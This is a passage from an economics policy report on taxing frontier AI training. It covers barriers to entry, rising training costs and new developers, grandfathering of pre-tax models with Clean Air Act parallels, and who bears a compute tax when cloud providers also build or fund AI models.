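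Finally, buyers don't all want the same thing. Goldstein and Salib note that one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and that some people prefer Claude's personality to ChatGPT's. Developers can then keep their customers without always having the best model. Polo illustrates why this matters with Schmalensee's simple model of advertising, in which a company that doubles its spending relative to a rival multiplies its relative sales by 2^k. When k is 1.5, a very large market supports three companies, and when k is 1.2 it supports six. When k is 1 or less, doubling relative spending at most doubles relative sales, and the number of companies has no upper limit. A proportional tax on the spending doesn't change the number of companies in this model either.

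Where copying or variety removes the limit on the number of companies, a flat fee matters more as a barrier, especially for followers with small budgets. A company that spends $10 million distilling a rival's model would owe $10 million under the 100 percent training tax in the table, but $5 billion under the flat fee. It could stay in business under the training tax, but it would pay very little tax on a model that might be nearly as dangerous as the original.

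## Have rising training costs kept new developers out since 2023?

Rising training costs have not stopped new companies from developing AI, but few have reached the frontier. The three leaders in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all trained large models before 2023. Newcomers have had more success staying some months behind the frontier, because the cost of matching an existing model falls over time, even as frontier training costs rise.

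### What a frontier model costs to train

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million or $80 million to train, depending on how the cost is calculated. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower figure, which covers only electricity and the part of the chips' working life that training used up. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* gives the higher figure, $79 million, which is closer to the price of renting the chips.

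By July 2025, the training cost was several times higher. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour.

Training costs rise 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Developers use about five times as much computing each year, while each dollar spent on chips buys about one and a half times as much as the year before. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its chart of Epoch AI's estimates ends in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

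The cost of the most expensive publicly known training run has risen more slowly. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that it was about ten times as high in July 2026 as in 2023, so it roughly doubled each year. Either growth has slowed, or the largest runs are missing from the data because developers now disclose little about their training. A scenario in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026.

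The final training run is also only a small part of the bill. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. Anthropic's spending on computing for all purposes rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

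Developers that follow the leaders face much lower training costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026.

### Who entered and who left

Several new companies began training large models as these costs rose. The table also includes two that started just before 2023 and soon gave up.

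| Company | Founded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its staff in June 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | Released Grok 4 in July 2025; became part of SpaceX in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Released Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
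| Mistral | 2023 | Still trains its own large models |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Planned to release no product before building superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026 |

xAI needed about two years to reach the frontier. Grok 4 scored 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, while the next best model scored 26.9 percent, as TBPN Digest reported in *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025).

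The Chinese newcomers started at a disadvantage. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, notes that the United States restricted exports of the most powerful training chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Even so, in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests and is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted six companies with scores above 50, up from two in early June. The four additions were Moonshot, SpaceX, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer founded in 2019. Meta returned with its Muse models after its free Llama models had fallen behind.

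Former staff of large AI developers founded the last three start-ups in the table. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and former OpenAI leaders helped found Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The start-ups' public results have been modest so far. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index in November, although a small model's score is weak evidence of what the company could train with more computing power. Safe Superintelligence planned to keep its work private, which would leave it out of rankings of public models.

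Adept is the clearest case of cost driving a company out. It said in 2024 that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before Microsoft hired its team, so a large budget was not enough to keep it competing. Both companies survived for a time with other plans, but many of their staff went to far larger companies.

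xAI's merger with SpaceX is different because SpaceX kept training frontier models. The merger reduced the number of independent companies without reducing the number of developers.

### How many companies compete at each level

In late 2026, three companies are at the frontier, about ten follow some months behind, and many more build on other companies' models.

| Level | Companies | What it takes |
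|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Billions of dollars a year for computing |
| Some months behind | Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Mistral | From roughly $140 million a year for research computing to billions |
| Building on others' models | Too many to count reliably | Little or no training |

A rich company can fall behind in AI and return within months. Google was not among the six companies that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index in July, but Gemini 4 Carbon put it second among companies in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. OpenAI then took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, well behind the 57 that Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra.

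Whether a model counts as being at the frontier depends on the test. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' tests. Artificial Analysis later changed those tests. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* then listed Kimi K3 at 44, and a September post archived by The Code listed Claude Fable 5 at 50. The gap had doubled from three points to six.

Of the followers, Meta and SpaceX have the strongest case for being counted as frontier developers. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work, Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6 percent of attempts and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 passed 5 percent, close to GPT-6 Astra's 4.8 percent. Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8 percent. This is one narrow test, but Meta and SpaceX were also among the five developers with the most computing power in late 2025, according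 to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

Estimates of the other followers' lag range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more for safety. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for.

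Companies that build on others' models avoid most of the training cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026), Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. But the largest free models are still expensive to run. An analyst told Morningstar, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that running Kimi K3 well takes a rack of chips costing $4 million to $6 million, though a small company can rent access instead.

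Cottier and colleagues predicted in 2024 that only the best-funded organizations would be able to pay for frontier training. That has largely come true, but many other developers still train models behind the frontier, and some of these models are as capable as the best ones of six months ago. These developers also matter for a tax on catastrophic risk, because their models can still be dangerous after better ones appear.

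### How newcomers paid, or avoided paying

Investors paid much of the new developers' costs. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, and Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. Other developers can draw on money from related businesses. Meta sells advertising, Alibaba sells goods and cloud computing, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

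These sources of money matter because many followers earn little from AI. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A company with patient investors or a rich parent can survive on little revenue, and it might survive a tax too, at least until its backers stop funding it.

Cheaper methods also helped new developers enter. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek's success that the leaders' high costs were not technically necessary. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a follower can learn from the leaders which experiments to skip. DeepSeek's low cost therefore does not prove that the leaders could have spent as little.

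Distillation is a more direct way to use the leaders' work. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even if each exchange had cost 10 cents, the total would have been $1.3 million, about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent in a year on computing for research and development.

Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of their research computing for final runs. MiniMax's share was about 23 percent, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, but Z.ai's was only 12 percent. With three companies and wide error margins, this is weak evidence that copying saves research. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed little to Moonshot's best model, and that good work on data, algorithms and training environments contributed more.

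### New limits on distillation and chips

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory does not ban distillation or charge for it, but it could raise costs for developers trying to catch up if American developers respond by checking customers more strictly and closing more accounts.

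People disagree about how much that would slow the followers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Restrictions on chips may set followers back more. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to these overseas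 chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, a yearly schedule would leave it about six months further behind just before each new release.

These restrictions raise costs for Chinese followers but not for the American leaders, so they are barriers to entry even by Stigler's definition.

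### How large would a training tax be?

A 20 percent tax would come to $98 million on a training run like Grok 4's and $300 million on one that cost $1.5 billion. Either sum would be tiny for a leading developer but large for a small one.

| Compared with | $98 million tax | $300 million tax |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's future spending commitments, about $895 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion | 1% | 3% |
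| xAI's January 2026 funding round, $20 billion | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Thinking Machines' 2025 funding round, about $2 billion | 5% | 15% |
| MiniMax's research computing over a year, $141 million | 70% | 213% |

Anthropic disclosed the commitments in a securities filing, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments span many years and are mostly for computing and infrastructure. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $98 million pays for less than a day of computing.

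A start-up with $2 billion could pay the 20 percent tax on one frontier run. The $1.5 billion cost of the run itself would be a larger problem, because it would take three quarters of the start-up's money before any experiments or salaries. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold each year, the tax would add about as much to the cost of a run as a two-month delay.

A percentage tax is much lighter for companies that train smaller models. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million over the year that Denain and Wu studied, so it would have owed about $6.4 million. A flat fee of $98 million would instead have taken most of its research computing budget. (A US tax might not reach a Chinese company at all, but MiniMax's accounts give a rare view of a small developer's budget.)

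A percentage tax would still affect developers unequally if it counted only final training runs. At 20 percent, it would have added 4.5 percent to MiniMax's research computing costs but only 1.9 percent to OpenAI's, because OpenAI spent a larger share on experiments. Taxing all research computing at that rate would have added 20 percent to both companies' costs, and OpenAI would have owed about $1 billion in 2024 instead of $96 million. Whether the tax counts experiments could therefore matter more than its rate.

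No government has tried such a tax on frontier training, so these comparisons show what companies could afford but not how they would respond. Training costs also rose while revenue was growing very fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Investors may have accepted higher costs because they expected higher sales, as Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict. A tax would raise costs without raising expected sales, so investors might react more sharply to it than to an equal rise in training costs.

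The record includes only companies that got far enough to appear in it. Some founders may never have started because of the cost of training, and nobody can count how many more a tax would have discouraged.

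## What happens if models trained before the tax are exempt?

Exempting models trained before the tax gives established developers an advantage, because newcomers would have to pay the tax to train comparable models. This advantage mostly fades within two years if the exemption covers only the original training. It can last much longer if the exemption also covers later improvements to those models.

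### Why governments exempt what already exists

Grandfathering means exempting what existed before a rule or tax began. It is the most common form of vintage-differentiated regulation, in which newer things face stricter rules than older ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, finds such rules throughout American law, from car emissions to building codes. They exist partly because pollution controls often cost less in a new plant than in an old one, and because changing the rules after someone has invested can seem unfair. Owners of existing plants can also lobby, while people who will own future plants usually don't know it yet. In the 1960s, for example, California car owners defeated a plan to require pollution controls on cars already on the road.

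For AI, a further argument for the exemption is that a tax cannot reduce training that has already happened. A surprise tax on past training could also make investors demand higher returns before they fund the next developer, which would hurt newcomers most.

But some of the risk continues after training, because someone can steal or misuse a model for as long as it exists. A charge on keeping the model gives its owner a reason to delete it, or to guard it better if the charge falls with better security.

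### What the exemption is worth

Suppose an incumbent spent $1 billion training a model before the tax began. With a 30 percent tax on training, an entrant has to pay $1.3 billion to train an equally good one. Only the entrant pays the extra $300 million, so the tax is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's definition.

The incumbent's advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, an entrant could match the old model after eight months for $500 million plus $150 million in tax. After two years, it would need $125 million plus $37.5 million in tax. The incumbent will also need a better model by then, and will have to pay tax on it.

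This changes if the incumbent can keep improving its old model tax-free. In the version of Sutton's model with three companies and a $100 billion market, a training tax doesn't change anyone's profit if everyone pays it. But if one company permanently escapes a 30 percent tax, the same equations with unequal costs show its market share rising from 33 to 38 percent and its profit from $3.7 billion to $6.1 billion, while the other two companies' profits fall to $2.7 billion each. All three survive in this example, but a rival that had barely been covering its costs would not.

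### The EU's longer deadline for older models

The EU has given older AI models a similar temporary exemption, though from safety and transparency rules rather than a tax. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. Models released in the EU since then must comply immediately, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were already on the EU market comply.

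The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes, but the amended *Article 111* keeps the 2027 deadline. For newer models, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* argues that the longer deadline is sensible because compliance takes a lot of time and effort. The Commission also promises, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to give particular consideration to newcomers, meaning companies that had no model in the most advanced category on the market before August 2025.

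The leading models of late 2026 came out well after the cutoff, so the longer deadline helps their developers only if the new releases count as versions of older models.

### What counts as new training?

A tax would raise the same question. The table shows several ways to build on the exempt $1 billion model. The costs are assumed, and the 30 percent tax applies only to new computing.

| Work on the old model | New computing | Tax |
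|---|---|---|
| Continued training, on more data | $400 million | $120 million |
| Fine-tuning, for particular tasks or behavior | $10 million | $3 million |
| Distillation into another model | $50 million | $15 million |
| Merging, by combining its weights with another model's | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Continued training is the easiest to tax, because it uses a lot of computing. Fine-tuning is harder, because a small run can change a model considerably. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have quickly made a material difference to open-weight models' capabilities with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original models.

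The Commission holds anyone who modifies another company's model using more than a third of its original training compute responsible for the modified version. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the threshold would be about $333 million. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that this threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats whatever the original developer does after the main pre-training run, the large first stage that builds a model's general abilities, as work on the same model.

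Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) finds support here for the argument that a developer can modify an old model and keep the longer deadline until it does a new pre-training run. If a tax used the same rule, incumbents could keep improving their exempt models untaxed until they did a new pre-training run, while newcomers would pay tax on their first one. Much of the reinforcement learning that now improves models happens after pre-training, so a large part of incumbents' training could go untaxed.

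Distillation and merging raise a different problem, because most of the new model's value comes from training that has already happened. When the Commission adds up the computing used to train a model, it includes the training of any models merged into it, but not the training of a model used only as a teacher for distillation. If a tax also left out the teacher, an incumbent could turn one exempt model into many cheap new ones. But if it counted the teacher's full cost each time, the tax on ten small models distilled from the same $1 billion model would come to $3 billion. Merging could lead to similar double charging unless companies got credit for tax they had already paid.

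An exemption can also help newcomers if it applies to the model rather than the company. A start-up could then download an exempt open-weight model and improve it on the same tax terms as its developer. This would lower the barrier to entry, but the tax would cover less of the risk.

### The rush before the start date

An exemption gives developers a reason to train before the tax begins. If a company plans a $1 billion run for just after the start date, it can save $300 million by finishing earlier.

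Training a model early to avoid the tax is more expensive, because training methods improve over time. If the cost of training a given model halves every eight months, training it three months earlier costs about 30 percent more, which cancels the saving from avoiding a 30 percent tax. A 30 percent tax would therefore mainly bring forward runs planned for its first three months, and a 100 percent tax would mainly bring forward those planned for its first eight. Developers might hurry more than this suggests, since they also value having a better model sooner.

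Only companies that already have the chips and staff could join such a rush, so it would add to the incumbents' advantage. Some might also cut back on safety testing to meet the deadline. If the tax exempted every training run started before the deadline, a company could begin a huge run on the last day and continue it for months.

Truck buyers similarly rushed to buy early when the United States tightened emissions rules between model years 2004 and 2010. The dealers' association NADA describes unprecedented purchases before new rules took effect, followed by layoffs and sudden drops in sales. Dealers have an interest in making such rules look costly, but buying early was a sensible way to avoid higher prices.

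Advance warning can also have good effects. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) finds that American electricity companies began preparing for pollution rules after a weak federal law in 1963. They built taller smokestacks and fitted equipment to catch soot. When strict rules arrived in the 1970s, plants that had opened since 1963 lost little output or productivity, while older plants lost a lot. But these companies expected the rules to cover the plants they were building. If they had expected an exemption, they would have had less reason to prepare.

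### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act provides the best evidence on what happens when an exemption lasts for decades. In 1977, Congress created New Source Review, a permitting program that in practice required large new coal boilers to have a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur dioxide from smoke. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates of $25 million to $150 million for a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made major modifications. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

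Old boilers might have survived for other reasons, so the researchers compared exempt boilers with ones that had to comply, accounting for their characteristics and for other state and federal sulfur rules. The program treated boilers differently depending on their size and use, which helped with the comparison. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), finds that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from roughly 4 percent to 1.6 percent. At those rates, about 72 percent of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the others. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The researchers put the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year.

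Earlier studies mostly agree that such rules keep old equipment in use, but they disagree about the effect on pollution. One study that Stavins describes found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but that a plant's age mostly had no clear effect on its emissions. Another estimated that stricter standards for new cars reduced sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, because drivers kept their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent at first, but after six years they were lower than they would have been without the stricter standards.

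Clay and colleagues even find that production moved from older plants to newer ones in counties with poor air quality. The two sets of results are compatible, because states often made old plants in those counties clean up despite the exemption. Bialek and colleagues also find that the exemption mattered less there.

An exemption that ends when the owner makes a major change can also discourage improvements. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) finds that stricter enforcement of New Source Review led companies to invest less in exempt plants that were at risk of losing their status, but had no discernible effect on emissions. An AI tax could create the same problem if retraining beyond a certain limit made the whole model taxable. A developer close to the limit might put off retraining that would make its model safer. Taxing only the additional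 training avoids this sudden jump in tax.

Coal boilers are an imperfect guide to AI, because keeping old models in use may do less harm than keeping old boilers running. Stavins expects exemptions to do more damage when equipment lasts longer, and boilers last for decades, while AI models become obsolete within a few years at most. Old boilers are also usually dirtier than new ones, whereas an old AI model is usually less capable than a new one and so may be less dangerous, even if its safeguards are weaker. An AI exemption is more worrying for its effect on competition, especially if it covers later improvements to the exempt models.

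### Alternatives to a permanent exemption

The table compares ways to treat the incumbent's $1 billion model under the same 30 percent tax.

| Treatment of existing models | Incumbent pays | Entrant pays for an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption, including improvements | Nothing | $300 million, plus 30% of further training |
| Tax on further training only | 30% of further training | $300 million, plus 30% of further training |
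| Exemption that expires after two years | $300 million, two years later | $300 million |
| One-time charge | $300 million | $300 million |
| Annual charge on all models in use, instead of a training tax | $100 million in the first year | $100 million in the first year |

Taxing further training removes the advantage that could last longest. The incumbent still keeps the original $300 million, but that is a reward for past investment and doesn't make its next improvement any cheaper.

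If the exemption expires, the incumbent gains only by paying the tax later. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a two-year delay is worth about $52 million. The incumbent could also avoid the tax by retiring the model before the exemption ends, which might be a good result if the model is dangerous.

A one-time charge on models trained before the tax closes the gap completely but does little for the entrant, which still needs $1.3 billion. As in Schmalensee's model, entry depends on the entrant's own costs. The charge would help mainly by discouraging developers from rushing to train models before the tax takes effect, provided the government announced it together with the tax.

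An annual charge makes entry less risky, because a company whose model fails can withdraw it and stop paying. It also discourages companies from keeping old models that earn little. The charge would have to cover models that developers use only in-house. It should also depend on what it would cost to train an equally capable model today. If it were based on original cost, after two years the incumbent would pay $100 million a year and an entrant with an equally capable model would pay only $12.5 million.

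The government could still compensate incumbents for past investment. When the United States began trading sulfur dioxide permits in the 1990s, it gave existing plants some of the permits for free, based on how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. Owners kept receiving permits even after closing a plant, so Bialek and colleagues think the free permits probably didn't affect which plants closed. An AI developer could similarly receive a fixed tax credit that it would keep after retiring its old model. The government would have to base the credit on training finished before it announced the tax, to avoid rewarding developers for rushing to train models before the tax began.

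## Who pays a tax on computing when cloud companies also build or fund AI?

AI developers that rent their computing would probably pay much of a tax on it, even if cloud companies were legally responsible for the tax. A tax on rentals alone would also favor companies such as Google, which own data centers and use them to build AI models. A charge on every hour of computing, rented or not, would not widen that advantage, but the government would have to measure how much computing companies do in their own data centers.

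### Why the legal taxpayer may not bear the tax

The incidence of a tax means who ends up bearing it, as opposed to who legally owes it. Faivre and Cen explain that whoever owes a tax may also not be the one who sends the money to the government. For example, a shopper owes sales tax, but the shop collects it and sends it in.

Pass-through is the share of a tax that buyers pay through higher prices. If many cloud companies compete and can all add capacity at the same cost, they already charge little more than that cost. They can't absorb a tax without losing money, so the price rises by the full amount of the tax. If there are only a few large suppliers, they earn a margin and may accept a smaller one rather than pass on the whole tax.

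In the Cournot model, where demand follows a straight line, the price with n suppliers is

P = (a + nc)/(n + 1).

A tax of t per unit raises the unit cost from c to c + t. If the number of suppliers, n, stays the same, the price rises by n/(n + 1) times the tax. A monopolist passes on half the tax, three suppliers pass on three quarters, and nine pass on 90 percent. In the earlier comparison with a flat fee, buyers paid the whole per-unit tax because one company left the market.

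Suppose three cloud companies rent out AI chips, and each chip-hour costs them 60 in arbitrary units. If a is 220, the price is 100. A charge of 20 per hour raises the price to 115, so renters bear 15 of the charge and the cloud companies bear 5. The result is the same if the law makes renters pay the charge, because the cloud companies then cut their price to 95 and renters still pay 115 in total.

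If instead each 1 percent rise in price always reduces demand by the same percentage, suppliers add a fixed percentage to their costs. The price would then rise from 100 to 133, an increase larger than the tax. Full pass-through lies between these two cases, so it is a reasonable assumption for a simple example.

### Taxing rentals or taxing every hour

Vertical integration means one company owns successive stages of production, such as data centers and AI models. An integrated developer gets a chip-hour at its production cost of 60, while a developer that rents pays 100. The table compares two taxes, assuming cloud companies pass the full tax on to renters.

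| Tax | Renter's cost | Integrated developer's cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 percent of the rental price | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 for every hour used, rented or not | 120 | 80 | 40 |

If cloud companies pass on only three quarters of a charge of 20, the renter pays 115. The gap grows to 55 if the charge covers only rentals, but shrinks to 35 if it covers every hour.

If the integrated developer could have earned 100 by renting out an hour, using that hour itself really costs it 100, not 60. The rental tax still favors it, because an outside developer has to value the hour at 120 or more, while the owner's own AI team only has to value it at 100. A charge on every hour removes this difference, because the owner's team then has to value the hour at 120 too.

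The tax also affects competition between the developers. Suppose three developers sell an AI service that takes one chip-hour per unit, and only one of them owns its chips. A tax on rented chip-hours raises the other two developers' costs by 20 per unit each. In the Cournot model, the price of the service rises by a quarter of the total increase in costs, or 10. The renters earn 10 less per unit, while the integrated developer earns 10 more. If the tax also covers chip-hours that developers supply themselves, the price rises by 15 and all three earn 5 less per unit.

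### Which developers rent, and from whom

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, obtained internal documents from three cloud companies and two AI developers. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. In return, the developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, so they compete with the developers they fund and supply.

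Anthropic's commitments are now far larger. The company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which cites its amended stock market filing of November 2, 2026. Anthropic has also arranged to use up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

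OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft, although it also rents computing from Amazon and Google. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its services, went to Microsoft, according to OpenAI accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

| Cloud supplier | Leading developers it supplies | Its own AI models | Its stake in developers |
|---|---|---|---|
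| Google | Anthropic and OpenAI | Gemini | Investor in Anthropic |
| Amazon | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Investor in both |
| Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Investor in both |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Grok | Owner of xAI, which develops Grok |

Of the three leading developers, Google is therefore integrated, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $17.0 billion in revenue. If a 20 percent rental tax had applied to all of that spending and its suppliers had passed it on in full, Anthropic would have paid about $2 billion more. Its operating loss would have grown from $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) to about $2.5 billion. Google would have owed nothing on the computing hours it used to train Gemini.

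To pass the tax on to its customers, Anthropic would have to raise prices by about 12 percent without losing any of them. But its customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some customers would probably move to Google, which would have no new tax to recover.

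*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that vertical integration and circular financing may further concentrate an already concentrated market. A tax on rented computing would increase the incentive to integrate.

### Building data centers to avoid the tax

Faivre and Cen warn that large companies may build or run their own data centers to avoid a tax on purchases of computing. In the chip-hour example, owning instead of renting saves 40 per hour without the tax and 60 with it. If setting up a data center has an extra fixed cost, a developer needs a third less computing to recover that cost when the tax is in place.

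Anthropic is already moving in this direction for other reasons. It warns in its filing that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs," since they also compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. If the law did not count these leases as purchases of computing, a 20 percent tax would raise about $25 billion less over that period.

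A start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month can't avoid the tax this way, because it has too little work to fill a data center. Such customers already have less choice. In a 2023 document that the FTC obtained, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing.

Avoiding the tax does nothing for safety either. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer trains it in its own building.

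### Measuring computing that nobody buys

Faivre and Cen say that a tax on internal use makes sense only as a charge per unit, such as per chip-hour. A percentage tax needs a price, and a company doesn't buy computing from itself.

A government could base the tax on a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another, but the company would have a reason to set that price low. In the example, a 20 percent tax on the market price of 100 is 20, which keeps the gap at 40. If the company values the hour at its cost of 60, it owes 12, and the gap grows to 48. If it claims a value of 30, it owes 6, and the gap grows to 54.

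Tax offices usually deal with this problem by estimating what unrelated companies would pay. AI computing may have no single such price. The FTC report notes that Google advertised discounts of about 56 percent on some AI chips over three years, and that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than certain advertised ones. It is also hard to treat a buyer and seller as unrelated when one owns part of the other.

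Contracts can make the amount paid unclear. Anthropic leases chips from the chip designer Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, at 9 percent interest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that the price of each group of chips is blacked out in the published contracts. A tax office could demand the full versions, but it would need to know which contracts to ask for. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen business ties, but both sides named only four of them.

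A tax on chip-hours can be calculated without prices, but it treats all chips alike. A charge of 20 adds 50% to the cost of an old chip that rents for 40, but only 10% to the cost of a new one that rents for 200. Developers that save money by using older chips would pay more tax for the same amount of work. The government could instead base the charge on how many calculations a chip can perform, although different designs suit different tasks.

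Cloud companies already count the computing hours they rent out, so they could probably count the hours their own teams use too. Checking the internal count would be harder, because customers have a reason to complain about a wrong bill, while nobody inside an integrated company gains from reporting more taxable hours. Inspectors would also have to separate AI from other work in the same data center.

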